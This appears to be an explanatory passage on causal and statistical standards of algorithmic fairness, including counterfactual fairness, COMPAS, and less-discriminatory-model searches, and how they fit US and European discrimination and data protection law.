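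These standards require a causal model, which most developers lack. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to do without one. They trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models, each paired with a version in which the protected attribute had no effect. Given a new dataset, the network predicts what the outcomes would be without that effect. The method still relies on causal assumptions, because the training data included only protected attributes with no confounders.

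### Is it demographic parity by another name?

Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity may seem to be the same standard because both remove 12 points from the hiring gap. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that they nearly are, and offer a theorem for each direction.

The first theorem is that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity. Such a model's predictions depend only on background factors, so if these are independent of sex, men and women get the same distribution of predictions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same for the Berkeley case, assuming no confounding. Under that assumption, Berkeley would fail the standard even if every department had treated men and women alike, because women's overall admission rate was lower. More generally, if nothing confounds the protected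 attribute and the rates differ between groups, auditors can conclude that a model is not counterfactually fair without working out the rest of the causal model.

The second theorem is that a trivial change turns any model that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter treat the model's prediction as the background factor. That prediction is independent of sex, as a background factor should be, so a second model that repeats it cannot depend on sex either.

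Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, rejects this second theorem in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He objects that calling a number a background factor does not mean it would have stayed the same if the applicant had been of the other sex.

The hiring firm's third model shows why he is right. Suppose that anyone who would have the certificate as a woman would also have it as a man. Then 40 percent of applicants would have it as either sex, 20 percent would have it only as men, and 40 percent would not have it in either case. Of the 600 women without a certificate, 200 would have had one as men. The model gives each of the 600 an 11 percent chance. If such a woman had been a man, she would have had a one in three chance of being certified. The model would have given her a 39 percent chance with the certificate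 and a 4 percent chance without it, which averages about 16 percent. Because this differs from 11 percent, the model is not counterfactually fair, even though it satisfies demographic parity.

Silva's own counterexample is more general. Suppose that a model converts each applicant's test score into

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the applicant's own sex, and then recommends everyone above 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, this is the top quarter of each sex, so demographic parity holds. Consider a man who is one standard deviation above the men's average. His position among women, had he been one, depends on the correlation ρ between the scores people would get as men and as women. If ρ is 1, he would be in the same position and the model would still recommend him. If ρ is 0.5, his chance of a recommendation as a woman would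 be only 42 percent. Nobody can measure ρ, even by experiment, because nobody takes the test as both.

The two standards coincide for some models under the strong assumption that sex shifts everyone's score by the same amount. Silva shows that they no longer coincide if the attribute is confounded or if the standard forbids only some of the attribute's effects.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result that a model with demographic parity can fail counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Their theorem that such a model satisfies counterfactual fairness covers the case in which the analyst may choose the causal model afterwards. This concedes most of the objection, because a firm with that freedom could pass the test however it treated individuals. But their first theorem matters in practice, because it shows that where nothing confounds the attribute, counterfactual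 fairness is at least as strict as demographic parity, so it also removes gaps that come from real qualifications.

They also compared methods on data about law students and two other datasets. Two simple methods for achieving demographic parity did better than three methods from the original paper on fairness, accuracy and speed. This is weak evidence against the standard itself. One of the three, as they implemented it, only left out the protected attributes, an approach Kusner and colleagues had shown to be inadequate. Silva adds that a method can fail because its causal model is wrong.

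### Forbidding only some effects

The first standard that Kilbertus and colleagues propose, no unresolved discrimination, allows sex to affect a model's output only through a resolving variable, which is one whose dependence on sex the analyst accepts. Department choice might be such a variable at Berkeley. The firm has to remove 5 points if the certificate is a resolving variable and all 12 if it is not. Without any resolving variables, the standard is a causal version of demographic parity, but it still allows a correlation between sex and the output that comes from a confounder.

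Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until somebody justifies it. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A model is then free of proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P=p)) = P(R | do(P=p′))

for all values p and p′ of the proxy P, where R is the prediction. Swapping the names on a CV is an experiment of this kind.

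A developer can avoid proxy discrimination by leaving out the proxy if it affects none of the model's other inputs. Otherwise the model may need the proxy to undo its effects. Suppose the girls' schools in a town don't teach technical drawing, and this lowers their pupils' scores on a mechanical test by four points. If a firm's model leaves out the school and ranks applicants by their test scores, applicants from these schools are still ranked on scores that are four points lower because of their schooling. To cancel the effect, the model has to include the school as an input and add four points to those applicants' scores.

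This standard is weak because it covers only the proxies on the analyst's list. If the list contains only first names, the model may still mark down applicants from women's sports clubs.

Path-specific fairness is the most flexible of these standards. The analyst chooses a set of forbidden paths, Π, and requires

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W]

where D is the decision, W is some or all of the information in the person's record, and D_{Π,A,a′} is the decision if the attribute changed to a′ along the forbidden paths only. If Π contains every path and W is the whole record, this is counterfactual fairness. If Π contains only the direct path, it is the standard that removes 5 points.

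*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a standard that allows some effects of race and forbids others, using the example of a college that admits people on a test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which can raise the score in two ways, by preparing people better for college and by giving them coaching for the test. The college might accept the first effect and forbid the second. To check an applicant's treatment, an analyst would keep her preparation the same, change only the coaching, and recalculate her score. But the college sees only a single score, which doesn't show how much came from preparation and how much from coaching.

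### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Plečko and Bareinboim split the whole raw gap into three parts, including the part that sex does not cause. With A = 1 for women and M for the certificate, the parts for the hiring firm are

Direct = P(Y(1, M(0))=1 | A=0) − P(Y(0)=1 | A=0)

Indirect = P(Y(1)=1 | A=0) − P(Y(1, M(0))=1 | A=0)

Spurious = P(Y(1)=1 | A=1) − P(Y(1)=1 | A=0)

and they add up to the gap. (Plečko and Bareinboim measure the last two in the opposite direction and subtract them.) The first two parts are the natural direct and indirect effects, averaged over the men only. The third compares the women with the men imagined as women. Any difference that remains cannot be an effect of sex. If the factory town accounts for 3 points, the figures are

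(26 − 31) + (22 − 26) + (19 − 22) = −5 − 4 − 3 = −12.

Researchers disagree about whether the last part counts as unfair. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Loftus, Russell and colleagues think that anyone who objects to it should also treat the confounder, here the town, as a protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim leave the choice to the law.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn the split into a test. A court or developer decides which of the three parts business necessity covers. Any part it doesn't cover must be zero in the model's predictions, and any part it covers must be as large in the predictions as in the real outcome. The second rule is a useful addition because the other standards don't limit the size of the effects they allow.

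For example, suppose that 80 percent of applicants with the certificate and 50 percent of the others would do the job well. Since 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have it, the certificate creates a 6-point gap between men and women in actual performance. If the model predicts 90 percent for applicants with the certificate and 40 percent for the rest, the gap in its predictions is 10 points. The model fails the test because it exaggerates how much the certificate matters.

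If business necessity covers nothing, the test amounts to demographic parity. If it covers everything, the test leads to predictive parity, which requires people with the same score to succeed at the same rate in every group. A model generally cannot satisfy both kinds of parity unless the groups have equal outcomes. Plečko and Bareinboim present them as two ends of a scale, on which a model's proper position depends on how much business necessity covers.

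They applied the test to COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. They imagined a court that allows differences arising from age and sex but forbids any effect of race, whether direct or through criminal record and current charge. They also built corrected predictions to meet these rules. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each part raised the figure for non-white people compared with white people, with 95 percent margins of error.

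| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 (±2.6) | 6.0 (±3.0) | −0.7 (±1.1) |
| Indirect, through record and charge | 5.1 (±1.2) | 7.7 (±1.5) | 0.3 (±2.0) |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 (±1.5) | 3.8 (±1.6) | 2.8 (±1.2) |

The three parts add up to a gap of about 8 points in reoffending, 17 in Northpointe's predictions and 2 in the corrected predictions. Northpointe's predictions fail on the direct and indirect parts but pass on the third, because 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2. The corrected predictions pass on all three, but Northpointe's scores came closer to indicating the same risk for both groups.

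The 6-point "direct" effect does not establish that Northpointe's program penalised people for their race as such, because it includes whatever the few variables in the dataset do not explain. If the program used other information, such as answers about work or family, the effect of that information would be part of the 6 points. Uneven policing may also bias the data on actual reoffending. If a court allowed the effect of criminal records, the rule that predictions must match outcomes would carry any such bias into the model.

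### Could everyone do better?

Nilforoshan and colleagues make the most serious argument against these standards. They imagine people who all want a college to produce graduates but differ in how much they value admitting an underrepresented group. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant with record x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the group, 0 if not)

where λ is zero or more. They prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that meets a path-specific standard, including counterfactual fairness, is worse for all of these people than some other policy that admits no more students. The same is true of a causal version of equalized odds. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, counterfactual fairness forced the college to admit everybody with the same probability, whatever their test scores. So did the standard that forbade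 only the effect of coaching.

The hiring example shows how a fairness standard can lead to a lottery. Suppose again that anyone who would have the certificate as a woman would also have it as a man, and that the model's only inputs are sex and the certificate.

- An uncertified man would also be uncertified as a woman, so he must have the same chance as an uncertified woman.
- An uncertified woman would have had a one in three chance of a certificate as a man. Her chance must therefore be one third of a certified man's chance plus two thirds of an uncertified man's.
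- Since her chance equals the uncertified man's, it must equal the certified man's too.
- A certified woman would also be certified as a man, so her chance is the same as his.

The model recommends 500 of the 2,000 applicants, giving each a 25 percent chance. On average, it recommends 250 women and 250 men, and 325 of the 500 would do the job well. If it instead recommended 251 certified women and 249 certified men, 400 would do the job well. Anyone who wants good workers, and who either welcomes more women or is indifferent to how many there are, should prefer the second set.

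How much the argument proves depends partly on its assumption about what information is available. The lottery arises because sex affects the only qualification available to the model. If the firm also had the results of an aptitude test that sex does not affect, a counterfactually fair model could use them. But extra information does not always help. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select people by age but still not by test score.

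The lottery also requires the effect of race to vary from person to person in ways the college cannot see. If race lowered every score in a group by the same amount, the college could meet the standard by lowering that group's cut-off by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that real effects are so uniform, and they seem to be right. Silva found that counterfactual fairness can coincide with demographic parity, a simpler test, under the same assumption of a uniform shift, so counterfactual fairness avoids the lottery most easily where it adds least to demographic parity.

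The theorem about worse policies also assumes that applicants' estimated value varies continuously. In the hiring example it takes only two values, so the theorem does not apply. If the firm recommends half of all certified applicants and nobody else, sex has no direct effect, and 400 of the 500 people recommended would do the job well. No other choice of 500 would include more good workers, so people who care only about good workers have no reason to change the policy.

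The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that everyone judges a policy only by its results. This excludes people who think an applicant has a right not to lose a place because of race even when the results would be better, yet discrimination law gives people this kind of right. The better policy in the hiring example recommends 63 percent of certified women and 42 percent of certified men. If it treated them alike, it would recommend 300 men and 200 women, and people who care enough about the number of women would prefer the lottery. So the policy that everybody prefers to the lottery is one that Title VII would normally forbid. The argument is a good reason to check how counterfactual fairness affects decisions before adopting it, but it doesn't show that the law should look only at results.

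### How well the standards fit the law

Plečko and Bareinboim equate disparate treatment law with a requirement that there be no direct effect. They treat disparate impact law, in its extreme form, as a ban on any effect, which business necessity then relaxes. This mapping is a reasonable first approximation. The standard that removes 5 points resembles a direct discrimination claim, because it compares people who differ in sex but have the same qualification. The standards that let an analyst exempt some variables or paths resemble an indirect discrimination claim with a business-necessity defence.

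In a direct discrimination claim, a court asks why the employer or lender acted, but a causal graph shows only which variables carried the effect. In redlining, for example, the effect counts as indirect on the graph because it passes through the address, yet the lender has discriminated directly. European law also treats some proxies, such as pregnancy, as the protected attribute itself. An analyst who relies on the graph would have to add a forbidden path for each of these cases.

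**Individuals and averages.** A standard that limits only the average effect can miss discrimination against individuals. In an extreme case that Loftus and colleagues describe, half of the predictions are favourable whichever value the attribute takes, yet changing the attribute would reverse every prediction. Counterfactual fairness rules this out because it applies to each person. In other respects it is stricter than a direct claim, since it also removes effects of sex that the employer did not create.

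Counterfactual fairness restricts only the effects of the protected attribute, whereas an indirect discrimination claim concerns the effects of an employer's practice. If the law protected political belief, the firm that picked 42 conservatives and 18 liberals could satisfy counterfactual fairness and still lose an indirect discrimination claim. Plečko and Bareinboim's framework handles this case better because it counts the gap as a spurious effect, which a court can refuse to exempt. However, none of these standards includes a test for less discriminatory alternatives. If business necessity covers the certificate, they allow a model to use it even when a practical test would select equally good workers with a smaller gap.

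**Using the attribute to correct the model.** The car insurer had to charge people of different races different premiums for the same taste in cars. Silva gives a similar example of two candidates with the same exam results, one of whom has a disability that cuts her study time. She would have done at least as well without the disability, and the other candidate would have done no better with it. A counterfactually fair model that averages each person's results with and without the disability will therefore rank her at least as high as the other candidate. When the attribute is race or sex, this kind of correction treats people with the same record differently, which may itself be direct discrimination.

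Silva also raises a practical objection to his own standard. If customers are prejudiced against a business owner, her business is more likely to fail, but a counterfactually fair prediction leaves out that risk. She may be left with a debt she cannot repay. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the losses. Without such help, a lender defending itself against an indirect discrimination claim would probably argue that it needs to count the risk.

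### A Finnish credit refusal

Sargeant and Magnusson start from British law and propose a standard that concerns a model's mistakes. Let p be a person's true probability of an outcome, such as repaying a loan, and let p̂ be the model's estimate. The error is ε = p̂ − p. Conditional estimation parity requires

E[ε | protected attribute, legitimate features] = E[ε | legitimate features]

or, in words, that among people with the same legitimate features, the average error is the same for every group. The idea is that the law sometimes accepts true differences between groups, but the people who build a model are responsible for differences that it creates by being wrong.

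If the certificate is a legitimate feature, the hiring model passes when it correctly predicts that 80 percent of certified applicants and 50 percent of the others will do well, even though its average prediction is 6 points higher for men. It fails if ratings from biased supervisors lead it to predict that only 75 percent of certified women will do well.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Sargeant and Magnusson advise developers to ask whether each feature could plausibly influence the outcome. Hair length, for example, correlates with sex but has no plausible effect on whether someone repays a loan. A postcode predicts flood risk well, but it should not affect whether someone deserves a university place.

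They apply the standard to a decision by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system used population statistics to score applicants by how common bad credit records were in groups defined by gender, first language, age and place of residence. It did not consider his income or financial situation. Finnish speakers scored lower than Swedish speakers, and men lower than women. The tribunal accepted that a bank may assess creditworthiness, but held that this means looking at the individual's own credit history, income and assets. It prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine.

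The standard fits the case well for language. The tribunal saw no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the two language groups, so on Sargeant and Magnusson's reading, the difference in scores was an error that the bank could have reduced by asking about income and debts.

Gender fits estimation parity less well. EU law bars lenders from using it in this way even if it predicts repayment accurately, so a model with no error could still break the law. Sargeant and Magnusson leave gender out of the true process that generates the outcome because the law prohibits its use, but a legal prohibition does not change who repays. It would be clearer to check separately whether changing a protected attribute changes the decision, and to use estimation parity for the remaining features. The first check would have quickly resolved the Finnish applicant's case, since the evidence showed that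 the bank would have given him the credit if he had been a woman.

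## Correcting a model within the law

The hiring firm's model recommends 310 men and 190 women. If the firm adjusts the model to recommend 250 of each, 60 fewer men are recommended, and a man left out may claim that the firm rejected him because of his sex. An American employer can therefore face a claim from women if it leaves the gap, or from men if it closes the gap in the wrong way.

### The discarded exam

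*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how an employer can get caught between the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. In 2003, New Haven held exams to choose new fire lieutenants and captains. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, along with 6 of 19 black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenant, and its rules allowed it to consider only the ten highest scorers, all of whom were white. The black pass rate was 54 percent of the white rate, far below four-fifths. Officials feared a disparate impact claim, so they threw out the results of both exams and promoted nobody.

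The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was disparate treatment, since the city had rejected the results because of the candidates' race. The pass rates were enough for a prima facie case of disparate impact, but the Court found no strong evidence that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. The city therefore had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case.

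The timing also mattered, because some candidates had studied for months and the city changed its mind after seeing who had passed. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to everybody. By the same logic, a firm should have more freedom to choose between models before it scores anyone than to withdraw recommendations afterwards. In a related distinction, Nachbar's *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) treats rejecting an old algorithm and adopting a new one as separate decisions with different legal requirements. This leaves firms more freedom than they may think, although he considers it extremely problematic to alter a process to produce balanced outcomes.

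The 2023 Harvard ruling concerned universities, but it also makes race-conscious corrections by employers harder to defend. The Court rejected broad aims such as diversity but still accepts a few purposes, including remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The Office of Legal Counsel now goes further and regards a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet it also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can be evidence of discrimination. These positions are hard to reconcile, since an employer would have to adopt the alternative because of its smaller disparity, but could not adopt it for the purpose of reducing the disparity.

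### Five ways to change one model

The table shows the usual corrections to the hiring firm's model. Each version recommends 500 people. As before, 80 percent of applicants with the trade certificate and 50 percent of the others would do the job well.

| Version | Certified men | Other men | Certified women | Other women | Gap | Would do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies past decisions | 45% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 12 points | 379 |
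| Sex deleted | 43% | 7% | 43% | 7% | 7.2 points | 379 |
| Sex deleted, first names kept | 45% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 12 points | 379 |
| Sex used only in training | 42.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 7 points | 378 |
| Sex and certificate deleted | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 325 |
| Separate cut-offs for men and women | 39% | 4% | 46% | 11% | 0 | 375 |

**Deleting the attribute.** Without data on sex, the model can only learn the average rate for people with and without the certificate. This removes the direct effect of sex almost completely. The certificate now makes a difference of 36 points instead of 35, because certificate holders are more often men and the model attributes part of the effect of being male to the certificate. But if the records include first names that reveal everyone's sex, the model can reproduce the old pattern exactly.

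Xiang writes in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that machine learning researchers call this method "fairness through unawareness" and widely consider it naive. Regulators have sometimes found it attractive. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield an algorithm from disparate impact claims if it predicted something valid, such as credit risk, without relying on protected attributes or close proxies. The department dropped the idea in 2020. The shield would have been easy to abuse because a model can combine many weak proxies into a strong one.

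Deleting race from a model can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Xiang cites a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues predicted college grades. Including race raised the predicted grades of the admitted students and could also raise the share who were black. This can happen when the same test score means different things for applicants from different backgrounds.

**Removing or reweighting proxies.** First names don't predict who can do the job, so the firm loses nothing by removing them. Removing the certificate closes the whole gap but leaves the firm with 54 fewer good workers. The firm can also reduce the certificate's weight. If certified applicants had a 35 percent chance of being hired and the others 15 percent, the gap would be 4 points and 355 of the 500 hires would do well. In either case the same rule applies to men and women, so no applicant can say that the result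 would have been different had they been of the other sex.

**Using the attribute only in training.** The firm can include sex as an input when it trains the model, so that the model separates the effect of sex from the effects of names and certificates. When scoring applicants, the firm enters the same value for everyone, halfway between the values for men and women. This leaves only the 7 points that come from the certificate, even if first names stay in the data, because names add nothing to the prediction once sex is an input.

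A riskier version penalises the model during training for any gap between men and women. The model isn't given applicants' sex when it is later used, so it learns to reward traits that are more common among women. If playing netball is one of those traits, men who play it gain, and women who never played may lose their places to them. The gap shrinks, but many of the people who benefit were not at a disadvantage. The firm would also be rewarding netball because of its connection with sex, which is uncomfortably close to choosing a postcode because of race.

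With **separate cut-offs**, the firm gets equal rates and loses only four good workers, but it treats certified men worse than certified women. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that grades all applicants against the average for their own sex, like the one in Silva's counterexample, would do this. American law thus rules out the method of equalising rates that loses the fewest good workers, because that method makes an individual's chances depend on sex. Britain allows a little more. Under the *Equality Act*, an employer may prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group to another who is equally qualified, provided that it judges each case separately.

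### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can often also train many models, perhaps a hundred, discard the inaccurate ones and use whichever has the smallest gap between groups. This is possible because training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the records, so the same method can produce many models that are about equally accurate but accept different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The developer needs to know people's race or sex to measure the gap, but neither has to be an input to the model.

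Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, searched for less discriminatory models on two public datasets. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and tested it on another. On US census data, used to predict who earns over $50,000, searching among decision trees cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points compared with the average model, with no significant loss of usefulness. Searching among random forests (which average many decision trees) cut it by only about 1 point, but the chosen models were also slightly more useful. With logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points, but usefulness fell too. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search had no measurable effect.

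A firm might object that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable when the groups really differ. Laufer and colleagues show how rarely this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as

U = (share of good candidates accepted) − λ × (share of bad candidates accepted)

where λ is the relative cost of accepting bad candidates. An alternative with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever U is no higher than

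U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad candidates, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of good candidates in each group, with group 1 having the higher share. In the hiring example, 680 of the 1,000 men and 620 of the 1,000 women would do well. With λ = 1,

U* = 1 − (1,000/1,300) × 0.06 ≈ 0.95

while the model that copies past decisions scores only about 0.12. It is nowhere near accurate enough for the objection to apply.

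This proves less than it seems to, however, because the alternative may have to pick out good workers whom no real model could identify. If the firm knows only who has a certificate, giving the certificate less weight always means hiring fewer good workers, as the table shows. To avoid this, the firm would need better information, perhaps from a practical test. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that firms can also reduce disparities by choosing a different type of model, not only by retraining the same type.

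Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model as close to the best one as it liked. The difficulty therefore excuses a firm only for falling slightly short of the best model.

### When to stop

The case law is unclear on how much a firm must spend searching for a less discriminatory model, and regulators have contradicted themselves. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, note that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative.

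They propose that a firm keep training models until

E[U_t − U_{t+1}] ≤ c/b

where U_t now stands for the gap of the best model after t attempts, c is the cost of training one more and b is the value of removing a whole unit of disparity. If a model costs $200 to train and the firm values each percentage point at $10,000, it can stop once the next model is likely to narrow the gap by less than 0.02 points. The firm can't know the expected gain, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, and the firm can show this to a court. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from one more model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was very small after fewer than ten.

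This is a good answer to the complaint that a search could go on forever. Its weak point is b, because a firm that puts a low value on reducing disparities can stop almost at once and still produce a valid certificate. A court would therefore have to examine b. The certificate also covers only retraining, not whether the firm should have used different inputs or tried to predict something else.

### When the claimant offers an alternative

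In a lawsuit, the claimant may have to produce a better model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward ways to find one require the firm's trained model or much of its training data, which an applicant can get only through the court.

A claimant who has the data can too easily find a model that looks better than the firm's. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that accepts everyone in the firm's old records who turned out well, rejects the others in those records, and accepts everyone who has applied since. It has perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity among the new applicants, but it is useless for hiring. A complicated model can do much the same by memorising its data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to match the accuracy of the firm's model, with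 a significantly smaller disparity, on people outside the data used to build it. A claimant who offers a huge neural network in place of a simple formula should have more to explain.

Hindsight can also distort judgments about a firm's past conduct. Suppose two models looked identical during development and the firm picked one at random. A year later, the applicants' results show that the other model would have had a smaller gap. The firm now has good reason to switch, but results it couldn't have seen when it chose are a poor basis for finding that it did wrong. Laufer and colleagues would judge past conduct by the data the firm had at the time, while acknowledging that using all the data gives the best forecast of future results.

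Their experiments support this caution. In the search among random forests trained on resampled census records, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data only 37 percent of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will usually reject some model that would have been better, so a court should not treat its records of the search as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Can causal evidence justify using race or sex?

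Xiang thinks courts should ask what a protected attribute does in a model, rather than whether it appears there. American law contains two ideas of equality. Anti-classification forbids treating people differently by race or sex, whereas anti-subordination calls for dismantling hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering group membership. Xiang hopes to reconcile them through causation. If discrimination means deciding "because of" race, and the data already contain an effect of race, a model that uses race to cancel that effect makes decisions that depend less on race.

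For example, suppose a model relies on ratings from applicants' previous supervisors, and an experiment shows that supervisors rate the same work five points lower when they think a woman did it. If the model ignores sex, it uses these ratings unadjusted. To treat equal work equally, the model has to add five points to women's ratings. The causal evidence justifies this correction, but it would not justify adding more points to make up for fewer women having a trade certificate.

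A man rated 78 when the cut-off is 80 could challenge the correction. It would raise a woman's 78 to 83, and she would pass, so his sex seems to be a but-for cause of his rejection. Xiang's supporters could reply that if he had been a woman, his supervisor would have rated the same work 73, and the correction would only have brought it back to 78. Both comparisons are coherent, but American courts usually keep the rest of the record fixed, which favours the man. If the ratings count as an employment test, the 1991 ban on adjusting scores also applies.

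The correction is also right only on average. One supervisor may take ten points off women's ratings and another none, so some women would get points they never lost. *Manhart* is an awkward precedent for such a correction, since the employer lost for applying a true average about women to every individual woman. If the five-point estimate came from past records instead of an experiment, a hidden difference in the work might explain the gap, and the correction would then be a preference.

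Xiang wrote before the Harvard ruling, which has made the argument harder to win. Evidence that a particular employer's ratings were biased would come closest to the specific, identified discrimination that the Court still allows governments to remedy. Even then, the employer would be safer using the evidence to repair its data. It could replace the supervisors' ratings with grades from anonymized work samples, which would remove the bias without giving women extra points.

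### Do corrections help individuals?

Developers often try to repair training data by equalizing the success rates across groups. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, tested whether this works, using data from an earlier experiment. Researchers had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19 percent of the applicants aged about 30 and 14 percent of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the résumés were comparable except for age, that gap measures discrimination by the employers.

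They trained models to imitate the employers and had each model recommend the top 16 percent of applicants. To make the correction, they randomly deleted older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false positive rates, meaning the share of applicants the model recommended among those who should not have got a callback.

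The employers' actual decisions were discriminatory, so they were a poor guide to who deserved a callback. Sariola and colleagues therefore estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback, and changed the outcomes that age seemed most likely to have decided, until older and younger applicants had equal callback rates. The corrected random forest seemed to overcorrect when measured against the original decisions, with a false positive rate about 3 points higher for older applicants. Measured against the repaired outcomes, its false positive rate was 4 points higher for younger applicants, and a neural network's was almost 10 points higher. Training the random forest on repaired outcomes as well reduced its gap to under 2 points, with a small loss of accuracy.

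The study is good evidence that a correction can equalise the training data without removing the discrimination, but weaker evidence that the method it proposes works. That method repaired both the training data and the test data, so a model trained on the repaired data was likely to do well on the test. Oddly, the printed algorithm selects the older applicants without a callback for whom being younger would have helped least, although they are the least likely to have suffered age discrimination. If this is more than a misprint, the repaired outcomes are unreliable.

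The researchers could have run a more direct test by changing each applicant's age group, which the models took as an input, and counting how many recommendations changed. This would not have required them to decide who deserved a callback.

Corrections can also do harm when the groups really differ. In *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Sariola describes making one group in the same data more qualified than the other. Popular methods for equalising outcomes then created discrimination because they treated the real difference in qualifications as bias.

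### European rules on sensitive data

All these searches and tests need data on protected attributes. Xiang reports that American companies often avoid collecting such data because they fear it will increase their liability. In Europe the obstacle is data protection law, which restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. These categories don't include sex or age, so a European firm can usually check for gaps by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

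The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaced this exception with a broader Article 4a. Under the wording in *AI Act Documents*, these providers may "exceptionally" process such data where strictly necessary for that purpose. The article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. While the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the strict necessity test and define the scope narrowly, according to the National Law Review.

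Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions. Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be inadequate for the purpose. The company must limit re-use of the data by technical means, protect them with up-to-date security and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

Article 4a allows a company to process the data, but it does not change what counts as discrimination. A firm may use applicants' ethnic origin to find out that its model marks down one group, and to choose a better model. If it then gives members of that group extra points, it still has to justify this under equality law. Once the firm has deleted the data, as it must, it can't easily check whether the bias returns in its next model, or show a court years later how it tested the old one.
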